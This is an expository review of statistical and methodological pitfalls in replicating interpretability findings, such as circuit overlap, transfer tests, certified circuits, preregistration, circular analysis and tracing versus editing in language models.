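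Even with the better scoring, the circuits still depended on wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts of the verb task in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but had almost nothing in common across groups. In one case, patching a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs into another prompt made the model favor singular verbs. Circuits also differed between templates in the other two tasks. Wu and colleagues concluded that a single circuit for a whole task may be unattainable, since there are endless ways to phrase a task.

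This does not necessarily contradict the overlap of 0.80 under paraphrase, because the two studies measured different things. Averaging scores over a whole data set can return much the same circuit every time, even if the model uses different circuits for individual prompts. The verb task, where the split was clear, is also the one task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase.

Wu and colleagues also asked whether training could merge the template circuits. In models trained to have few nonzero weights, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks increased by a similar amount. The models may just have been reusing the same parts for unrelated purposes.

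They are less worried about variation between individual prompts. They measure unfaithfulness as

|1 − circuit's effect / full model's effect|,

where the effect is the change in output from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. If the full model's effect is 0.8 and the circuit's is 0.6, unfaithfulness is 0.25. If the two effects are 0.01 and 0.21, the gap is still 0.2, but unfaithfulness is 20. The extreme scores in their data came mostly from prompts on which the model's own effect was close to zero, so they call this variation largely benign. Their argument applies to a ratio that measures the quality of a circuit. It does not explain away the variation in exact patching effects that Méloux and colleagues found, because those effects were not divided by anything.

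### Testing a circuit on prompts it did not come from

Overlap measures how many parts two circuits share. Testing whether a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another is usually more informative.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits transfer across 32 variants of four tasks. In the entity task, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must say what box D contains. The variants differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, such as whether the question concerned the first object in the list or the eighth. For each variant, they discovered a circuit on 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of connections, and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a transfer as failed only if the circuit performed worse than the other variant's own circuit by more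 than the noise they estimated by bootstrapping the test prompts.

Across 136 pairs of variants in three models, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for seven. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The entity task supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. In a task of completing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred in both directions. The noise estimate leaves out the variation from rediscovering a circuit on another 600 prompts, so some of the smaller failures may be due to sampling error.

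Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median J was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

High faithfulness on a mixed data set doesn't show that one mechanism handles all of it. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mixture of arithmetic and entity prompts, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entities. Yet the circuit found from arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on entities, and the one found from entities alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The mixed circuit contained parts of both single-task circuits. Finding it again on another sample of the same mixture wouldn't reveal this.

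Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the opposite pattern, in which circuits looked different but worked interchangeably. Their models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence of unrelated words, and only the words' frequency in the training data varied. In each of five Pythia models, they ran discovery on three separate samples for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which produced 75 circuits in total. In the largest model, the average J was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. The gap was statistically clear in all five models but never exceeded 0.032.

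They then added the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits to a core that all the conditions shared. These connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own, whereas connections that did something specific to rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests detected the difference. In the main experiment, the transfer test would probably have missed an advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

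These results are compatible with the failed transfers between variants, since making a word rarer changes much less than moving the question from the first object to the eighth. Wu and colleagues treat different circuits for different templates as a sign that the model uses redundant algorithms. This conflicts with the standard of Makou and colleagues, by which low overlap cannot establish redundancy without a transfer test. Near-zero overlap suggests redundancy much more strongly than an overlap of 0.37, but researchers still need to run the test for each pair of templates.

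### Stable circuits that are not specific

A circuit can also replicate well because it contains parts that the model uses for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in six tasks and five models. They defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of that task's prompt circuits. They measured consistency as the share of each prompt's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated circuits on 200 held-out prompts and compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits.

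| Unit | Median consistency | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feedforward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were very consistent, but ablating the circuit for addition harmed performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were specific, but few of the neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them feedforward blocks. These circuits would easily pass a replication that only checks whether the same components recur, so a replication should also include prompts from an unrelated task.

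*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) applied a stricter test to attention heads in three models with seven to eight billion parameters. In one case, ablating five selected heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on prompts that involved adding and subtracting clock times, and by at most 0.486 nats on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. These results suggest that the head signals which operation to perform.

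If so, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The log-probability of the answer to the addition prompt did rise by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from a prompt with the same operation as the target. The transfer was therefore not specific to addition, and the head was carrying something about the prompt in general. Quirke ran the full test in roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and task and found no clean transfer of an operation in any of them. These heads may still matter for the tasks, but the results do not support naming them after an operation.

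### New training runs, models and teams

There is little evidence on whether localizations replicate across training runs. Quirke trained a tiny transformer three times on addition and subtraction, changing only the random seed, and found, in only one of the three models, a compact internal state that could switch the operation. Someone who had trained only that model could have reported that such networks use this state to choose an operation. Checkpoints from a single run can't show whether a localization replicates across runs, because they share the same starting weights.

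Labels like "layer 19" and "head 7" don't identify equivalent parts in a model with a different number of layers. To replicate a localization in a new model, a researcher has to restate the claim in terms of relative depth or function and repeat the search in that model. For example, the claim might be that sentiment is easiest to read between half and two thirds of the way through the model. Makou and colleagues describe earlier work by Tigges and colleagues, which followed circuits through training and across several sizes of Pythia model. It found that the algorithm stayed much the same while the components that carried it out changed.

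An independent team can catch mistakes that none of these changes would reveal. Huang found faulty code that ablated a mixture of heads instead of one, and it would have given the same wrong ranking on any number of new prompts. Another team will also make its own choices of method, which can affect the circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani found that two scoring methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an average J of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average of 0.56. Teams may also test circuits differently. Some studies keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, including connections that discovery rejected, and Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

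If a second team uses a different scoring method and finds different components, nobody can tell whether the original finding was wrong or the difference comes from the scoring method. It is better to repeat the original method with new code before changing the method.

### What Certified Circuits guarantee

Bootstrapping shows how much a circuit changes on average. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a worst-case guarantee instead. Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

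1. Delete each example from the data set at random with probability p, and run the algorithm on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the algorithm selects each component.
3. Certify a component as part of the circuit if it is selected in more than a share τ of runs, after allowing for sampling error. Certify it as outside the circuit if it is left out that often.
4. Abstain on everything else, and leave those components out of the circuit.

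The guarantee covers any data set that differs from the original by at most r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. To see why it works, suppose someone replaces r examples. In a share pʳ of the runs, the random deletion removes all of the replaced examples, so the result is the same as before. The edits can therefore change how often the algorithm selects a component by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that began above τ will stay above one half if pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ, which gives

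r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For image models, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula then gives 1.17, so the certificate covers a change to one image. Covering five changes with the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the examples in each run. In larger data sets, Anani and colleagues cover 59 changes, which requires deleting nearly 99% of the examples.

On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer connections. On a set of difficult photographs, a certified circuit for a class of object was 94% accurate, compared with 7% for the full model. The gains on images are harder to interpret, because each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, and a circuit that gave that class as its answer to every picture would score 100%.

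The certificate does not extend to new wording. Rewriting 200 prompts counts as 200 edits, far outside the radius. If every prompt shares the same quirk, every random subset shares it too, and the method will certify the components that respond to the quirk. The certificate also doesn't cover other models or scoring methods, and it doesn't measure how large a component's effect is.

### Planning a replication and reporting a failure

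For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap reruns and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean J is above 0.8. Only one of the eight model-task combinations in their own bootstrap results exceeds that threshold. With 100 reruns, the share of circuits that contain a given connection has a standard error of at most five percentage points. When each rerun takes a lot of compute, a few fresh samples are still useful. Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU hours for their study and estimated that two to five samples per condition would be enough to reliably detect the small differences they found.

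The sample size for replicating a single effect should be based on the corrected estimate, not the inflated one. Suppose the researcher with the film reviews will count the replication as a success if layer 19's accuracy is significantly above 80%, in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the true accuracy were 87%, as first reported, about 180 new sentences would give an 80% chance of success. If it is really 84%, 180 sentences would give only about a 37% chance, so the replication would probably fail even though the effect is real. The researcher would need about 580 sentences to have an 80% chance of success.

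Preregistration means writing down the analysis, preferably in a public record with a date, before running it. For a localization claim, the record should fix:

- the exact model, the component and the code that measures it;
- the new prompts or the rule for generating them, the corrupted versions, and any rule for excluding prompts;
- the cutoff for including a connection, if the replication rediscovers a circuit. Makou and colleagues set theirs on the control condition so that it would not favor any frequency band;
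- the controls, including matched random components and an unrelated task;
- the result that will count as success at each level.

The criterion for success should match the claim. For a claim about an effect, the researcher can require that the confidence interval lie above a minimum useful size and that the effect exceed the controls. For new wording, the rule that Rai and colleagues used works well, with results reported for each template because a failure on one may not be visible in the average. A claim that particular connections make up the circuit also needs high overlap. If the circuit transfers but the overlap is low, only the effect has replicated, not the list of connections.

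The record should also include the conditions for counting a negative result. Quirke set such conditions in advance for an experiment that tried to steer the operation a model performed. The model had to answer enough of the original questions correctly, a simple substitution of prompts had to work, and at least one steering strength had to change the output while preserving answers that should have stayed the same. The test in Qwen met the conditions, so its failure to steer the answer counted against the claim. The test in Llama did not, so Quirke reported it as invalid, not as evidence for or against the claim.

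A valid test can still be inconclusive. If layer 19 classifies 82% of 180 new sentences correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 88%, which includes both the 80% threshold and the original 87%. The researcher should report the interval and call the replication inconclusive. If the whole interval is below the threshold, the replication has failed, and the researcher should report the failure next to the original result and state which change caused it. If the layer works on new film reviews but fails on rewritten ones, the results still support a claim about the original kind of review.

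## Checking what a clean held-out result still does not show

The researcher with the film reviews could choose layer 19 using one set of sentences, measure it on another, have a second team replicate the result, and still make a false claim. Testing on new sentences guards against patterns that exist only in the original sample, but not against a selection rule that largely determines what the researcher will find, because the same rule gives the same answer on any sample. Language localizers drew this kind of objection, since a rule that favors outlier neurons will pick them again on new sentences.

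### Findings that come from the selection rule

In the same audit that measured the drop in d′ on held-out data, Wu and colleagues found a clear example among neurons that respond to numbers. They gave the models prompts of the form "The number is n", with n from 1 to 40, and ranked neurons by the linear correlation between their activation and n. All the top neurons were monotonic, with activation that rose or fell steadily as n increased. This seems to show that models represent numbers differently from brains, where neuroscientists have described neurons with bell-shaped responses that peak at one preferred number.

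Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with n was almost certain to put monotonic neurons at the top. If a neuron's activation peaks in the middle of the range and falls off equally on both sides, its linear correlation with n is zero, however reliably it responds. Wu and colleagues counted a neuron as bell-shaped only if a quadratic curve explained over 0.15 more of the variance in its activation than a straight line did. The line must then explain less than 0.85 of the variance, so the neuron's correlation with n must be below √0.85, or about 0.92. Monotonic neurons have no such limit, and they will still be monotonic on held-out numbers.

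The remedy is to select neurons again with a second criterion that could have given the opposite answer. When Wu and colleagues instead kept the 30 neurons that a quadratic curve fitted best on held-out numbers, the bell-shaped share ranged from none in several Qwen models to 43% in Llama-3.1-70B. Every model had bell-shaped neurons somewhere, even if none were among its 30. The exact shares depend on the 0.15 cutoff, and the new criterion would miss other kinds of neurons, such as one that responds to every multiple of ten, because a quadratic curve has only one turning point.

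In another part of the audit, the conclusion depended on how Wu and colleagues measured a neuron's importance. They looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English, zeroed the top-ranked ones, and measured how much worse the model predicted held-out sentences in each language. They first ranked neurons by gradient times activation, which estimates how much each neuron affects the model's predictions. Zeroing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, while zeroing the English neurons hurt English significantly more in only five. With this ranking, the results could suggest that these models have specialized machinery for Chinese but not for English.

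They then reranked the neurons in nine of the models by how much more strongly each one fired for one language than for the other. The effect was now significant for Chinese in seven models and for English in seven. The asymmetry in the counts had disappeared, although the paper describes it as reversed. Both rankings support only the weaker claim that most models have some neurons that matter more for one language.

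Antverg and Belinkov (2021) described a related problem in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. Researchers commonly trained a probe to predict a grammatical property such as tense, used the probe to rank neurons, and then judged the ranking by how well the same probe performed using only the top-ranked neurons. A high score could mean that the ranking was good, or only that the probe was good.

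To separate the quality of a ranking from the quality of the probe, Antverg and Belinkov tried each ranking with two probes, along with random and reversed rankings, for 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In about half of them, one probe given random neurons, or even the supposedly least relevant ones, could beat the other probe given its own top-ranked neurons. The probe that was usually more accurate was also better at memorizing which words had which label, an advantage unrelated to the ranking.

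They then tested the rankings without any probe. They shifted the top neurons toward their average activation for another value of the property, such as plural instead of singular, and counted how often the model's predicted word changed only in that property. For Spanish singular and plural at the last layer, shifting 80 neurons chosen by a simple ranking of differences in average activation changed 40% of predictions this way. Shifting 140 neurons chosen by the more accurate probe's ranking changed 16%. Pairing each ranking with different probes shows whether a score is due to the ranking, and intervening on the neurons shows whether the model uses them.

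### Rediscovering what was already known

A result can also hold up on new data because it follows from established facts. Rubinov called this circular analysis of knowledge in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*. It happens when a researcher proposes a new feature of a system and tests it against a null model that omits the known facts behind that feature, so the test is almost certain to reject the null model.

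In a worked example, Rubinov tests whether a toy network of brain regions has a "controllable core", a group of regions that need little stimulation to become active. The network scores 3.02 on a measure of this. Random networks with the same number of connections per region have a median score of 2.72, which makes the core look significant (p < 0.01). But neuroscientists already know that brain regions form clusters. Random networks that also reproduce the clusters have a median of 3.00, and the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.36), so the core exists but adds nothing to what the clusters already explain.

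The remedy is to include known facts in the null. Film reviews contain words like "delightful" and "dreadful", so the researcher should compare the layer 19 probe with one given only the words in each sentence, without their order. Only the improvement over that probe could be evidence that the layers compute something about sentiment. The test of geographic knowledge used the same kind of baseline, keeping a model's trained embeddings and randomizing its later layers.

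Such a null is harder to build when existing knowledge is scattered across a large literature. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience*, a follow-up to Rubinov's study, describes the task as daunting. Repeating a known result isn't always harmful. Linda Douw, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, told The Transmitter that it becomes a problem when researchers think their finding should replace or revise existing knowledge.

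Automated research is another way to make this mistake. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent that experimented on the parts of a circuit and described what each one did. Its descriptions agreed fairly well with those in six published analyses. But Claude Opus 4.1, the language model behind the agent, had memorized at least one of these circuits, the one that works out whether Mary or John receives an object. When asked, it could list that circuit's heads and their roles without running any experiments.

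Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its experiments at all by mixing scrambled results into the real ones. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so the agent was not working from memory alone. Below that level accuracy barely fell. The agent may have been relying partly on memory, or it may still have been able to detect the pattern despite the noise. They also proposed a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged.

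### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Circularity is only one source of false localization claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure, and held-out data mainly help with the first.

| Failure | What goes wrong | In the film-review study | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, seed or settings, or lacks a correction for the search | Layer 19 scores 87% when its true accuracy is 84% | New data, larger samples, corrections |
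| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | The model combines weak signals from many layers, so no single layer explains much | A wider range of explanations |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two heads each carry the sentiment, and either is enough | Interventions that tell the explanations apart |
| Mismatch with the claim | The study measures something other than what it claims | The researcher reports probe accuracy as evidence that the model uses sentiment | A measurement of what the claim is about |

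The five GPT-2 heads that mattered for addition as well as copying are an example of the last failure. Their held-out effect was real, but it did not support calling them copying heads.

The paper treats non-identifiability as the most fundamental problem and illustrates it with a tiny system. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either component alone is enough to produce it.

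Suppose a researcher tests circuits by setting everything outside them to zero, and finds that a circuit containing only component A reproduces the output perfectly, as does one containing only component B. The two circuits would still tie on new inputs, however many the researcher tested. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both components but can't decide between the other two, because exchanging A and B leaves the system unchanged. A sweep that ablates one component at a time finds neither, because either one is enough to produce the output when the other is removed.

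Forcing one component to 1 while the input is 0 breaks the tie:

| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components matches the full system in every column. Forcing A to 1 amounts to activation patching, since 1 is the value A would have on the other input. A researcher who has only the first two columns should report that either path is sufficient, not just the one the search returned. In a large network, the backup paths may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

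### When faithfulness favors the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that faithfulness scores can also misrank circuits. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits for the same task. The faithfulness score measured how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. A separate test on 100 other prompts measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for a year-completion task, an acceptable answer. They counted a pair as misranked when the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second test.

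They ran four discovery methods on four tasks in pretrained language models, replacing activations outside each circuit with ones from other prompts. The worse circuit scored better on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss was small, between 0.9 and 2 percentage points of held-out performance. With only 100 test prompts, some of these pairs could easily change order on another sample. The two tests also measure different things, since a circuit can match the model's top answer more often while matching its probabilities less well.

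Other results are harder to attribute to near-ties. When Geng and colleagues made variants of a published circuit for the year task and replaced outside activations with zeros, the worse variant had the better faithfulness score in 53.4% of pairs, and it was worse by an average of 25.5 points. Switching to another faithfulness score isn't a reliable fix. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons among the discovered circuits for the four tasks, the worse circuit did better on all three scores they tried.

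They think this happens because replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it. A circuit may then score well because it tolerates the replacements, not because it does what the full model does. To test this, they restored some of the full model's original activations outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then got the higher faithfulness score, including on held-out prompts. They tried up to 50 sets of activations per pair and counted the pair if any set worked, so 96 is a generous count. But in 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the possible locations was enough, which suggests that a few missing inputs can determine the ranking.

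A faithfulness test can also miss large differences between a circuit and the model if the model answers nearly all the test prompts correctly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested several circuits for the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. A circuit that explains the model's behavior should reproduce its mistakes too. Studies that discard the prompts the model answers incorrectly cannot check this.

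### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers often try to confirm a localization by editing the model at that location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that this can be a poor test. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer recalls the fact, then restores the original activations at one group of layers. The score is the share of the lost probability that returns:

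tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p original − p noised),

where p is the probability of the correct answer. They then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one by changing the weights of a single layer.

If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects. Across 652 facts in the model GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

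The edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But this isn't the whole explanation, because tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation even when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. They concluded that the two methods answer different questions. Tracing finds activations that carry a fact while the model processes a sentence, and editing finds weights that can change the answer. An edit at one layer may override information that the model carries in other layers.

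Later work has mostly strengthened the warning about using edits as evidence. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined attention heads that a search had linked to truthfulness. With a simple intervention, editing the selected heads gave very different results from editing 16 random ones. Once the experimenters optimized the intervention for each set, the random heads often worked just as well. A location can therefore look special against a matched random control only because the intervention was too crude to work elsewhere.

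The relationship between tracing and editing also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing effects and editing success correlated at 0.98 across the layers of LLaDA, but only at 0.33 across those of Dream. Three localization methods agreed closely in both models, so researchers could not use that agreement to tell where editing would work.

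Tracing may not give a single location for a fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. Researchers may also have been tracing the wrong stage. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes targeting the layers that look up a fact rather than the later ones that extract the answer, because a fact that remains in the residual stream may still be recoverable by another route.

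These questions would be easier to settle if researchers knew where a model stored something. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using one localization method's output as the ground truth for another is circular, because it measures only whether the two agree. *LACUNA* instead fixes the storage location before the model sees the data, so localization methods can be tested against a known target. A method that finds this planted knowledge might still miss knowledge that a model stored without that constraint.

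### How much to demand of an explanation

Some researchers take the realist view that a network runs one particular algorithm and interpretability should find it. They can object that only one explanation is true, even though several may fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this but replies that it gives realists even more reason to look for evidence that singles out the true explanation. In the two-path system, the correct answer is that both components contribute, and a study that tests only ordinary inputs will not find it.

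A pragmatist judges an explanation by its usefulness. Someone who wants to edit a fact, for example, can try edits at several layers and choose the best, without settling where the fact is stored. This is a good reply to the worry that an explanation may not be unique, but claims of usefulness can also be false, so they still need held-out data and controls. A selected sentiment probe may be less accurate than reported, and a simple count of positive and negative words may predict sentiment equally well.

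Exploratory work has a stronger case for exemption. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes such work from its requirements because the purpose is to generate hypotheses, not to test them. Most of the checks require a claim to test, and at the start of a project there often isn't one. Researchers find claims worth testing by looking at odd neurons, changing the prompts and trying other ranking rules. If they had to correct for every plot they looked at, they would probably look at fewer, and a false lead does little harm if the next step is a proper test.

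The exemption depends on honest labeling, as the brain-imaging researchers agreed in 2010. A researcher can report that layer 19 scored highest of the 32 layers on these 200 sentences and that nobody has tested it on other sentences. Both facts should appear wherever the paper mentions the result, including in the abstract. Once someone chooses layer 19 for a monitoring system or cites 87% as its accuracy, the result is no longer exploratory and needs the tests that the researcher put off.
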